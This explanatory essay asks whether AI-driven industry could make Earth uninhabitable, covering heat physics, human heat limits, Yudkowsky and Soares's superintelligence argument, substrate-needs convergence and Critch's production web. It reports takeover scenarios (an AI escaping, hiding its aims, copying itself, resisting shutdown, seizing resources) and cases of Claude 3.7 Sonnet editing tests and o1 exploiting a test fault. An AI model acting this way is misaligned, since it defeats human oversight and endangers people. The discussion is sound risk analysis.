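# Could AI activity make Earth uninhabitable for humans?

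## Earth's heat balance and the limits of human survival

The claim that AI activity could make Earth uninhabitable for humans concerns the side effects of AI-driven industry (its energy use, waste heat, emissions, land use and pollution), not attacks by machines. One version starts from the data centres that companies run today, and the other from a future machine economy that builds its own factories and power plants and keeps expanding without human labour. Here, "uninhabitable" means that no region is left where people could survive and feed themselves, which is a stricter sense than much of the climate literature uses.

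### The heat balance

Earth gains nearly all its heat from sunlight and loses it by radiating infrared to space. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, an astrobiology paper on how long industrial civilisations can last on Earth-like planets, write the balance in one line:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre (W/m²). It is divided by 4 because a sphere's surface has four times the area of the disc that faces the Sun. A is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3. Earth therefore absorbs about 238 W/m² on average, or some 120,000 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts) over its entire surface, while all human energy use is roughly 20 TW. Q is the waste heat from this energy use, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its purpose.

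On the right-hand side, T is the surface temperature in kelvin (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius), σ is a physical constant, and τ is the effective share of the surface's radiation that gets past the greenhouse gases. At today's average of 288 K, or 15 °C, τ is about 0.6. With no greenhouse gases, τ would be 1, and the same sunlight would keep the surface at only 255 K, well below freezing.

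Earth's temperature is stable because the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of temperature. A surface 1% warmer, or about 3 K, radiates 4% more heat, or nearly 10 W/m². Each extra watt per square metre of heating therefore warms the surface by about 0.3 K before heat loss matches heat gain again.

Climate scientists express a disturbance of this kind as a radiative forcing, a change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre of its surface, so that they can compare quite different causes. Balbi and Lingam put the forcing from human greenhouse gas emissions at 2.7 W/m² and that from today's waste heat at about 0.04 W/m².

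Climate sensitivity is how much a given forcing eventually warms the planet, after feedbacks. Doubling carbon dioxide, for example, produces a forcing of a little under 4 W/m². The bare equation converts that to just over 1 K of warming, but the real figure is about 3 K, because warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and because melting ice exposes darker ground. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023), a review chapter, gives the latest range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, as probably 2.5 to 4 °C per doubling, and very probably 2 to 5 °C. The bare equation therefore understates warming by a factor of two or three, and Balbi and Lingam regard their temperatures as underestimates. The sensitivity may also change in a much hotter climate. Kemp cites one simple model in which low cloud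 decks break up abruptly at high carbon dioxide levels, adding about 8 °C to the warming that triggered the loss.

### Heat and the human body

A resting person produces about 100 W of heat and has to get rid of it. Skin normally stays at or below 35 °C, a couple of degrees cooler than the body's core, so that heat flows outward. In hot air, the body loses most of its heat by evaporating sweat. The wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a fully ventilated thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, measures how well evaporation can cool the skin. Once it passes 35 °C, no amount of sweat or wind can bring skin below 35 °C, and body temperature climbs. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, argued from this that the human survival limit is close to a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for exposures of about six hours, though they allowed that this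 could be off by a degree or two. Fitness and acclimatisation do not change the limit, because it follows from thermodynamics.

They then asked how much global warming would produce such conditions. In weather records for 1999 to 2008, wet-bulb temperature never went above 31 °C anywhere, and the most common yearly peak was 26 to 27 °C. A rise of 5 °C in those peaks would push some places over the limit, and a rise of 8.5 °C would bring the typical place to it. In their climate model, though, the peaks rose by only 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the poles. Rises of 5 and 8.5 °C in the peaks would therefore take roughly 7 and 11 °C of global warming. These figures are close to the paper's main results, which are that the first lethal zones appear at about 7 °C and cover the places where most people now live at 11 to 12 °C. *Observational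 and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that more detailed climate models reach 35 °C wet-bulb in the Persian Gulf and South Asia at only 3 to 4 °C of warming, though not every year.

Sherwood and Huber's limit applies to a naked person at rest in the shade, soaked with water in a gale. Physiologists have since tested volunteers in climate chambers under more ordinary conditions to find the point at which core temperature starts to climb and does not level off. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, reports values around 30 to 31 °C wet-bulb under some protocols. Larry Kenney, whose group ran many of these tests, told the Penn State Institute of Energy and the Environment that the threshold is near 31 °C for healthy young adults and lower for older ones. Grist reported that a University of Ottawa team found a range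 of 26 to 31 °C. In dry heat, the wet-bulb limit can be lower still. Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, used a US Army model and found that even a barely active person reaches the limit at 50 °C and 5% humidity, where the wet-bulb temperature is only about 21 °C.

The lower limits from the chamber tests mark where the body starts to build up heat, which kills the old and the sick first and the healthy only if it continues. Sherwood and Huber estimated that 58% of the world's population in 2005 already lived where the yearly peak wet-bulb temperature reached 26 °C or more. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that the European heatwave of 2003 and the Russian heatwave of 2010 killed people at wet-bulb temperatures under 28 °C. If 31 °C replaces 35 °C in Sherwood and Huber's calculation, the typical place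 crosses the limit at about 6 °C of global warming instead of 11 or 12 °C, which would be a catastrophe but would not leave the planet empty of people.

Some evidence also suggests a higher limit. *HomoTherm*, a 2026 modelling paper, compared four models of human heat exchange. The model that fixes skin temperature at 35 °C reproduced the 35 °C wet-bulb limit, while the other three put the limit for survival above 37 °C. A body sheds heat more easily when its skin and core are hotter, but its core temperature then reaches fever levels. The wet-bulb temperature that causes death, as opposed to strain, is therefore uncertain by several degrees in both directions. Marino doubts that a single limit exists, since sun, wind, water, clothing and exertion all change it.

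### Food webs and crops

Warming may also kill the species people depend on for food before it kills people directly. In *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change*, Strona and Bradshaw (2018) simulated 2,000 virtual Earths, gradually heating half of them and cooling the other half. Each had plants and animals linked in food webs, with realistic temperature tolerances. In one set of runs, species died out only when the temperature moved outside their own tolerance, while in another they also died out if they lost too much of their food. When the simulation included these food-related extinctions, diversity on the heated Earths collapsed at around 5 °C of warming, and even the extremely hardy tardigrades died out. They compare this with the end-Permian extinction, the worst in the fossil record, which came with a rise of about 6 °C. Balbi and Lingam take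 6 K from this work as their threshold for the collapse of the biosphere.

Strona and Bradshaw's simulation is a weak basis for a claim about people. It covers land only and heats the whole planet almost evenly, so it has few of the cool pockets where species have survived past disasters, and Strona and Bradshaw say they do not mean that Earth would be sterilised. Plants die first in the simulation because their upper temperature limits are low, with a median of about 24 °C compared with 35 °C for animals. But the plant limits come from records of where each species grows today, not from the temperatures that kill it. The fossil record is also evidence against taking the simulation literally. Sherwood and Huber note that some 50 million years ago the world was perhaps 10 °C warmer than now and mammals lived through it, with the larger groups averaging about a tenth of their later body mass.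 The main difference is probably speed, since life had a very long time to adjust to that climate and would have far less if industry caused the heating.

Farming has no threshold as clear as the wet-bulb limit. Crops differ in what they tolerate, and growers can move them, water them or breed new ones, but Strona and Bradshaw's simulation includes none of these adaptations. Sherwood and Huber mention unprecedented agricultural stress in the tropics after only a few degrees of warming. That is far short of worldwide failure, and the point at which farming would fail worldwide is much less certain than the limits of the human body.

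### Three levels of uninhabitable

Writers on this subject use "uninhabitable" for at least three conditions, which lie tens of degrees apart.

- Large regions are lethal outdoors. This is the 12 K threshold in Balbi and Lingam, and it comes from Sherwood and Huber.
- No refuge remains anywhere, including the poles, high ground and cooled shelters. Only at this point is Earth uninhabitable in the strict sense.
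- The planet loses its liquid water. Balbi and Lingam put the start of this at about 42 K of warming.

The 42 K figure is the warming at which Earth would enter a moist greenhouse state. In today's climate, most water vapour freezes out as it rises, so very little escapes. On a hot enough planet, the vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes into space, gradually depleting the oceans. The studies that Balbi and Lingam cite place this change at an average surface temperature of 330 K, give or take 10 K, or a warming of 32 to 52 K. This is only an outer physical limit, because people outdoors would die before the oceans were lost. An average of 330 K is 57 °C, hotter than the most extreme air temperatures in Sherwood and Huber's weather data.

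A runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans boil away, is even more extreme. Kemp reports that in 2009 the IPCC gave human activity virtually no chance of causing one, but he treats newer cloud modelling as a reason not to rule it out entirely. However, the IPCC was judging emissions from human activity, and coal reserves would not limit an economy that kept adding heat from nuclear power.

Little is known about where between 12 K and 42 K of warming the last refuge would disappear. Sherwood and Huber give no temperature for it, since they were concerned with people as currently distributed, but their results show that much land would remain habitable at the lower end. They describe 10 °C of warming as close to halving habitable land. In their simulation of such a world, even Siberia has wet-bulb peaks above any in the present-day tropics, which is dangerous but within the 35 °C limit for most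 of the year. A cold or high place where the yearly wet-bulb peak is 15 °C today would need 20 °C of local warming to reach 35 °C. Polar regions warm faster than the global average and mountains nearer the equator do not, so a rough guess, not based on any climate model, is that the last outdoor refuge would be lost at 15 to 30 K of global warming.

Cooled shelters would let people survive greater warming. Sherwood and Huber concede that, with air conditioning, a region that reaches a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C might remain habitable. They object that air conditioning would be unaffordable for billions of people and for most livestock, that it would not protect outdoor workers or the biosphere, and that every power cut would threaten lives. These are good reasons to expect enormous loss of life but weaker reasons to expect extinction, because a few well-supplied communities would be enough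 for the species to continue. Those communities would have to grow food indoors, or in whatever cool areas remained, and keep their machinery running for generations. We cannot tell from heat physiology whether anyone could do that on a planet 20 K warmer.

### What climate researchers say about extinction

Ordinary climate change is the nearest thing to a test case. Kemp's chapter surveys the few writers who have taken a clear position on it, and they disagree. Mark Lynas, a science writer, concludes from the geological record that 5 or 6 °C of warming could lead to human extinction. David Wallace-Wells, the journalist who wrote *The Uninhabitable Earth*, expects people to survive any foreseeable warming. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at 1 in 1,000. The philosopher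 William MacAskill finds it hard to see how even extreme warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation.

Kemp finds Lynas the most persuasive of the four and is scathing about the philosophers, Ord and MacAskill, for replacing a hard question with an easier one. Ord asked whether the direct effects of warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether they would make large-scale agriculture impossible. Both answered no. Kemp objects that this doesn't show humanity would survive, because war, disease and institutional collapse could cause extinction on a planet still able to support people. He is right about extinction, but the questions he calls easier are the ones that matter for whether Earth would become uninhabitable, and both answers suggest that the warming fossil fuels might cause would not make it so.

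Kemp himself thinks nobody knows. He doubts that any single hazard would cause human extinction, but he sketches a way it could happen with only about 4.5 °C of warming. In this scenario, energy-hungry machine learning helps drive up emissions, a scheme to dim sunlight fails after a nuclear war, temperatures rise quickly again within decades, and an engineered smallpox strain kills the survivors. AI's energy use plays a small part as one of many pressures in the scenario.

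He also complains that researchers have neglected the hottest cases. In a survey by *Nature*, more than 60% of the IPCC authors who replied expected at least 3 °C of warming by 2100, yet fewer than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports concern 3 °C or more, and the share has been falling from one report to the next. To threaten every refuge, a machine economy would have to warm the planet by several times 3 °C, and the evidence about such temperatures is limited to a few physiological limits, some simple models and the fossil record.

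## The view that a superintelligence would ruin Earth as a side effect

The best-known argument that machines would heat Earth that much comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its long online supplement. The argument starts with the goals of AI systems and reaches the climate only at the end. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has studied AI risk for more than 20 years. They believe that a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone on Earth if anyone built one with methods like today's. They argue that it could do so without ill will, by using the planet for something else.

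The idea is older than the book. *More Was Possible*, a critical review in the magazine Asterisk, traces the basic story to mailing lists, white papers and blogs from 2005 to 2008. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the environmental part "infrastructure profusion", meaning that an AI turns much of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and wrecks humanity's future in the process. In one of his examples, an AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, converts the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computers to work on it. In another, an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips never stops building because it can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly.

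### The argument step by step

Developers train an AI by adjusting it until it behaves well enough, rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody fully understands the result. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described such systems as grown, not crafted. He expects them to end up with drives that match what developers want during training but diverge from it later. Similarly, evolution gave humans a taste for sweet and fatty food that kept our ancestors healthy but now leads people to eat Oreos. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives an AI example, in which a system that learned to win human approval might, with more power, drug people so that they express happiness. Such an AI would be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue goals its makers did not intend. People might have no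 place in those goals, even if the AI did not hate them.

AIs with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Soares calls it central to the case, because it connects strange goals to human deaths. More energy and matter help with almost any goal, including those that concern only computation. In the supplement, under *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, he and Yudkowsky point out that an AI with no interest in the physical world would still need matter and energy to build processors and keep them cool. People likewise dig enormous pits for copper without any inborn love of it.

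They also think that an AI would be very unlikely to decide it had enough resources. They discuss this in their supplement, under *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* A diver who runs out of air wants oxygen only until there is enough of it, but a diver who also wants to improve the world can always use more resources. Similarly, an AI with many goals would keep wanting more if even one of them could never be fully satisfied. Even an AI that only wanted to paint a particular car red could spend more energy checking the colour and building defences against anyone who might repaint it.

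The AI then has to gain control of industry or build its own. Soares notes that humans started with nothing on the savannah and worked their way up to chip factories, and he expects machines that could automate science and engineering to do the same. The book illustrates this with a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its developers and eventually invents molecular machines and fusion reactors.

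With fusion power, waste heat would limit industrial growth long before fuel did. Earth's surface would radiate nearly three times as much heat at 100 °C as at 15 °C, so a planet too hot for people could support more industry than a comfortable one. An AI indifferent to life would have little reason to stop expanding until the heat began to hamper its own equipment. Sable's story ends roughly this way, according to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*. The fusion plants multiply until Earth is too hot for humans but not for factories, and the oceans boil away as coolant.

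People would die long before that, from heat or hunger. Soares compares them to ants that die under a skyscraper because its builders never thought about them.

### Which outcomes are environmental ruin

Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways a superintelligence could end humanity, not all of which involve making Earth uninhabitable. The clearest case that does is an Earth covered with power plants and factories, running at the highest level that heat limits allow. A review in Mindplex, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, reports that they think waste heat or industrial byproducts alone would be enough to make Earth uninhabitable. In this scenario, people die because the air is too hot or toxic, or because nothing edible grows any more.

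An AI could also block Earth's sunlight by building a Dyson sphere or swarm, a vast set of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its output. Earth would go dark and freeze. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for it. He thinks an AI that did not care about Earth would refuse even that, just as a man with $170 billion does not hand over $77 because someone else could use it.

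An AI could also shade Earth and heat it at the same time. If it blocked the sunlight and its machines released the same amount of heat on the ground, the average temperature would hardly change, but crops would still fail for lack of light.

A third possibility is that the AI burns the biosphere for fuel. In his post *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. If that is right, the fuel would matter only to an AI in a great hurry. Soares thinks it might be, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach and even a small delay could mean losing some of them.

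Burning forests and fields for fuel would ruin the environment people live in. Using human bodies as raw material, which Soares also expects, would kill people directly rather than by ruining their environment, so it belongs with the other ways an AI might kill deliberately. Dismantling the planet for its matter is an extreme case because it would leave no environment at all. The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, mentions organic matter turned into computers, boiled oceans and a darkened Earth in its account of the book. Only the boiled oceans and the darkened Earth are environmental ruin in the plain sense, and only the boiled oceans come from industry on Earth.

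### The comparison with lost habitats

Much of the argument's appeal comes from a comparison with animals that have lost habitat to people. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone wants them dead. People wanted the land and timber where chimpanzees lived. There was plenty of land elsewhere, but that didn't protect the chimpanzees, because people could use both. An AI could likewise use both Earth and the rest of the solar system.

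Human effects on other species are good evidence that one species can destroy another's habitat without meaning to, but much weaker evidence for extinction. Chimpanzees are endangered but not extinct, and building a skyscraper kills the ants on the site without threatening ants in general. Many wild species survive because people never found a use for every piece of land, and others because people protect them.

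Neither reason for survival carries over easily to machines. People breathe the same air as chimpanzees and depend on the same ecosystems, so they would suffer badly if they made the planet unfit for large mammals. A machine economy that needed no crops or breathable air would not have this reason to keep the planet habitable, and in that respect the comparison understates the danger.

People's protection depends on whether an AI would care about them at all. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"*, a 2024 forum discussion, includes the objection that humans do care a little about creatures with no power over them, since we kill cows for a significant gain but would not do so for a trivial one. In his post, Soares draws the opposite lesson from horses, whose numbers collapsed when cars arrived. The remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them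 around. He agrees that an AI that felt that way about humans would not kill them, but says that nobody knows how to build one.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Soares and Yudkowsky add that an AI might care a little about humans in a way we wouldn't welcome. Soares says that humans liked wolves and bred them into dogs, and both suspect that even keen conservationists, given enough power, would edit the nastier parasites out of nature. An AI might similarly keep people only after changing them to suit itself. That is frightening, but it counts against the claim that an AI would ruin Earth, because an AI that kept humans alive, even altered ones, would have to preserve some place where they could live.

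### Which steps the conclusion needs

The last steps of the argument, which rest on physics and biology, are hard to fault. If industry on Earth kept growing without limit, the heat would eventually kill everyone. By the heat balance in the previous section, making large regions lethal outdoors would take hundreds of times today's energy use, and removing every refuge would take more.

The steps about motives and power cannot be checked in the same way. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, passed on a listener's complaint that climate scientists have data and models while people worried about AI have hand-wavy theory. Soares conceded that he had no meaningful statistics. He compared the problem to choosing a dictator by putting a candidate in charge of a mock village for a week, where a decent person and a patient tyrant would both behave well. This is a fair defence of the reasoning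 about motives, but it also means that the most doubtful part of the argument has the least evidence.

Some common objections dispute claims that the argument does not need. It does not require an AI to be malicious or conscious. Soares says that rapid self-improvement, in which an AI keeps redesigning itself to be smarter, is not central either. Even superintelligence may be unnecessary. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* warns that AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and so prevail if they acted together.

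The AI doesn't have to want unlimited resources, either. An AI that wanted the resources of a few solar systems and would then stop could ruin Earth just as thoroughly as one that never stopped, because it would have to start on Earth. An AI that could meet its goals with one nuclear power plant would not change the climate. The argument requires only that an AI want more than Earth can supply while people are living on it.

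The conclusion requires an AI that cares too little about people to keep Earth habitable, controls industry on the scale of the whole planet, and keeps building here until the heat is lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares say little about the last condition except that an AI would use both Earth and space. Yet heat would hinder even an indifferent AI, since power plants lose efficiency in hot surroundings and processors become harder to cool. At some point, putting the next reactor in orbit would take fewer resources than building it on the ground. We can't tell from the AI's indifference alone whether that point would come before or after the last people die.

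Humans might also die before the AI's industry made Earth too hot to live on. Soares thinks human death would have more than one sufficient cause, since an AI might kill people early to stop them from building a rival to it.

### Objections about goals

Greenberg argued to Soares that AI systems are already getting easier to control, and that GPT-5 behaves far better than GPT-3 did. Soares answered that a system would behave well in training whether it had the right goals or goals that merely happened to overlap with them. Someone watching early humans reproduce very successfully would not have predicted birth control. He thinks we can learn more from the cases that go wrong. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests that its code was supposed to pass, and when users complained, it apologised and did it again less visibly.

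Soares is right that good behaviour today is weak evidence about what a far more powerful system would do. But the bad behaviour is not strong evidence for his conclusion either, because editing a test to get a good score is very different from seeking ever more energy and matter.

Another objection is that an AI could reach a point where it has enough, as many people do. Soares replies that people who stop chasing promotion usually do so because they want something else, such as time with their families. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, he and Yudkowsky add that companies make more money from persistent AIs than from lazy ones. Yudkowsky's example is OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a piece of software during a security test in 2024. A fault in the test had kept the software from starting, but o1 found another fault and used it to start the software and make it print the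 answer. o1 was impressively persistent, but its task had a definite end.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give a more technical reply under *Can we just make it lazy?*: "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." A satisficing AI accepts any result that is good enough, so it would have no objection to building a second AI that never stopped, if that was an easy way to get the job done. This is true, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to build one, and the AI could just as well choose one of the many harmless ways of finishing. For the argument to lead to planetary ruin, they have to assume that AIs capable of very hard work will mostly turn into maximisers, which always prefer a slightly better result. They believe this and say that research so far supports it.

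Short time horizons would also weaken an AI's incentive to acquire resources. *Why might general intelligences have long term goals* points out that an AI that wants to bite an apple it is already holding doesn't need to gather anything first. This is only limited reassurance, because companies want AI systems that can carry out long projects. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Redwood Research suggests that developers could give an AI the things it wants that are easy to provide, so that it has less reason to take control. Redwood accepts that this would no longer be safe once such AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity.

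### Objections about control

People could also switch the machines off. Soares would like every data centre to have an off switch and monitoring for danger, but says that no such system exists. A superintelligence that aimed to keep running would hide that aim until it had copies of itself elsewhere. In September 2026, the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that, according to the latest International AI Safety Report, current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, concealment and resisting shutdown, though Axios added that some AI agents had recently acted on their own in malicious ways. The article describes weapons and attacks on infrastructure as the ways AI might kill everyone, and does not mention a ruined environment.

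To overheat the planet, an AI that had escaped onto other people's computers would still have to take over or replace the mines, steelworks and power stations that people own, run and repair. Sable does this with molecular machines that nobody has yet built. Without such an invention, the AI would need human help for years while it built its own industry, which would give people time to notice and refuse. But they might not want to refuse if the factories were profitable and each owner feared falling behind the others.

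## The view that competing machine industries would make Earth unliveable

Factory owners who keep building because their rivals do could create a planet-wide machine economy without any AI seizing control. Some researchers think competition would then make Earth unliveable, even if that was no person's or machine's goal. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen reach this conclusion by treating self-sustaining machinery as something that evolves, while AI researcher Andrew Critch does so by treating it as a market.

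### Substrate-needs convergence

Landry and Ellen call their theory substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material something is made of, mostly silicon and metal for machines and carbon compounds for living things. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a later series of posts explaining the theory, limits it to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems. Today's AI is far from self-sufficient, because people mine its metals, make its chips and repair its servers.

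To last without people, machinery would have to maintain and copy itself. Every part wears out, so the system would need to run the mines, chemical works, chip plants and assembly lines that make replacements. Its parts would also come to differ from one another. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which sets out the theory as a chain of nine steps, lists several ways this could happen: cosmic rays flip bits in memory, programs learn new code from the data they take in, new hardware differs from old, and working parts connect to each other in new ways.

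Some of these differences would affect how many copies of a part exist later. Suppose one version of a factory's control software happens to order more machines of its own kind than the plan requires. Next year more machines will run that version, although nobody chose it. Over many rounds, parts that help keep themselves in existence crowd out parts that only serve the system's original goals. Instrumental convergence depends on what an AI wants, but this process would work even if no part of the machinery wanted anything. The post compares this process to cancer, in which the immune system suppresses most cancerous cells but a few escape and kill the body.

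The theory also holds that machines and living things need different surroundings. Manufacturers make silicon wafers at temperatures and with chemicals that would kill a person. A finished chip works without oxygen and tolerates a wider range of temperatures and pressures than a human body does. Landry and Ellen argue that as the machinery spread, it would push the planet towards conditions that suit machines and in which people could not live.

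An AI in charge of the system might notice this and try to stop it. Landry and Ellen answer that keeping the system true to its goals would take more control than any system can have. Sensors are noisy and models leave things out, so even a superintelligence could not foresee every effect of its actions. The post contrasts a gas in a closed container with three bodies orbiting each other. The motions of the gas molecules average out, so the pressure is easy to predict, but tiny errors in a model of the three bodies grow until its predictions are useless. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI's mistakes will grow too. Ellen adds that checking the effects of one piece of code takes more code, which has effects of its own. Correction might even make the danger harder to see, because any harmful variants that survived would be those the checks had missed.

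Landry and Ellen conclude that no self-sufficient machine ecosystem can stay compatible with life, whatever goals it starts with, and that the only safe course is not to build one. Such machinery, like an indifferent superintelligence, would not depend on the living world and so would have no need to preserve it.

### Whether control could keep up with selection

The argument depends on the claim about control. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues only that the theory is plausible, and says that proving this premise is beyond its scope. When a commenter asked for a link to the proof, Ellen answered that a formal version would be no use to people until they understood the premises, which took long conversations. Ellen also complained that a well-known researcher had read a little, found one claim that looked false and dismissed the rest. That dismissal may have been unfair, but a claim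 that something is impossible for every conceivable system needs a proof that others can check, and here we have only informal reasons.

Those reasons show that control is always incomplete, but not that it always fails. For example, some space telescopes stay in unstable orbits for years because engineers measure their drift and correct it with short thruster burns. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one critic argued that people run complicated systems with very low failure rates by staying well within safe limits and adding backups, and expected a superintelligence to be better at this than we are.

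Copying errors are the easiest kind to suppress. If a system keeps three copies of its code and always uses the majority version, an error survives only when two copies go wrong in the same place between checks. If the chance of an error in a given place is one in a million in any one copy, the chance of two is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority is about one in a hundred quadrillion. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the method doesn't protect against a design flaw that all the copies share.

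Ellen accepts that machines can correct errors in single bits very reliably, and that backups work well in aircraft, where the code does not constantly change. But he argues that a learning system keeps changing its code, so it has no clean original against which to check a new skill or a new connection between factories. A reply in the same discussion cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though the company and its regulator had tightened their controls after two earlier crashes.

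The lost door shows that control can fail, but the theory depends on failures that spread. A loose door on one aircraft does not cause loose doors on others, but a habit of skipping inspections to save money might spread if the manufacturers that did it took business from those that didn't. Harmful selection is therefore easier to imagine among rival companies than within a system whose single owner can remove any part that multiplies too fast, though Landry and Ellen think their theory applies equally to both.

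A post on Redwood Research's blog, written with Alek Westover and Anshul Khandelwal, proposes a more modest hypothesis: enough successive modifications can misalign an AI, even if developers select each one for good behaviour on fixed but unreliable tests. Its author doesn't think this always holds. The hypothesis is much easier to believe than a claim of impossibility, but it doesn't concern the state of the planet.

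Critics also argue that deliberate design works much faster than selection. Ellen responds that people developed the camera far more quickly than evolution produced the eye, but a camera can't heal or clean itself, because selection acts on every physical effect of a thing and designers think of only some of them. He is right about cameras, but speed matters more here, because a part that multiplies too fast needs many generations to take over, and a designer who notices it can replace it in one. Even the comparison with cancer is less alarming than it sounds, since the immune system, which nobody designed, works well enough that most people don't die of cancer. The post leaves open whether an AI would control such parts better or worse than the immune system controls cancer.

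Another commenter asked why a superintelligence that cared about people wouldn't foresee the danger and shut itself down, like a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will soon make him kill his neighbours. A defender of the theory replied that an AI that found lasting alignment impossible might give up on it and pursue something else. But the theory is supposed to hold whatever goals the AI starts with, so the commenter can assume one that cares about people. If that AI shut itself down, Landry and Ellen would still be right that no such system stays safe for ever, but people would survive.

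### What machines need from their surroundings

Today's AI industry provides little evidence that machines need a planet hostile to life. Data centres mostly run at temperatures in which people can work, and their operators use a lot of energy to keep them cool. Chip plants use furnaces and poisonous gases, but they confine these lethal conditions to small volumes inside sealed equipment, in halls where people work.

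Machines can also tolerate heat without needing it. Processors are easier to cool in cold air, so selection based only on machines' needs would tend to favour a cooler planet. Dangerous heat would be waste heat from the machines. Water doesn't fit the theory well either, because chip plants wash wafers in large amounts of very pure water and many data centres evaporate water to carry away heat. Corrosion is the best case for a real conflict, because oxygen and moisture attack metal, and machines that ran on sunlight or nuclear power could do without either in the air.

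Ellen considers temperature a misleading example because machines can measure and regulate it. He thinks countless subtler conditions would also matter to the machines, and that their controls couldn't track them. Nobody can test this claim without knowing what those conditions are. Critics have also suggested that a well-meaning AI could put its industry on other planets or rebuild itself from biological parts. Ellen replies that the first idea assumes the AI can stay well-meaning, and that the second would produce something other than the artificial system his theory describes.

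Even if machines did not need conditions opposite to ours, their waste and use of land could still ruin Earth. The damage would then depend mainly on how much industry there was and whether anyone limited it. Evolution would matter only if it weakened those limits.

### The production web

In the 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes how a market could remove the limits. "Multipolar" means that several actors are powerful and none controls the rest. His story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning. Software companies turn it into "management assistants", and managers find that these can run their staff for them. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly all automate more.

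The most automated companies close deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with each other. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together, these companies can supply everything they need. Critch calls this closed loop the production web. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all of its human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages, and the public enjoys plentiful cheap goods.

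People lose control during these good years. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors little to follow. Competition cases depend on showing that consumers are worse off, which is hard when prices are so low. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the machines are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals don't include human survival, the facilities are everywhere, heavily defended and essential to daily life. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

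Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, and add damage to the climate. In their best case, people shut the companies down and live through decades of hardship, possibly including famine. In their worst case, people fight a war against the companies or die out before they can organise a defence. Critch and Russell compare the web of companies to an algal bloom, which feeds on sunlight and materials from the sea without human involvement and sometimes releases toxins that harm swimmers and sea life.

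Critch wrote several versions to show that the details hardly matter. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which retells the story, explains that countries would compete for such companies because the companies bring in a lot of money and don't need schools or hospitals.

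All the versions end the same way because competition drives each of them. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that keeps heading towards the same outcome no matter who carries out each step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the post and comments as tkgilbert, explains that we can then learn more from the structure of the market, including its monopolies, unions and regulation, than from the choices of particular firms. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough.

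### Objections to the production web

Critics of the post asked why a fully automated company that still served its shareholders would use its resources against their interests, since shareholders also need food and air. In the 2023 version, the companies' software learns its aims by imitating business leaders and comes to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Software with those aims might expand forever, but then each company's AI is already misaligned, and competition is only part of the problem.

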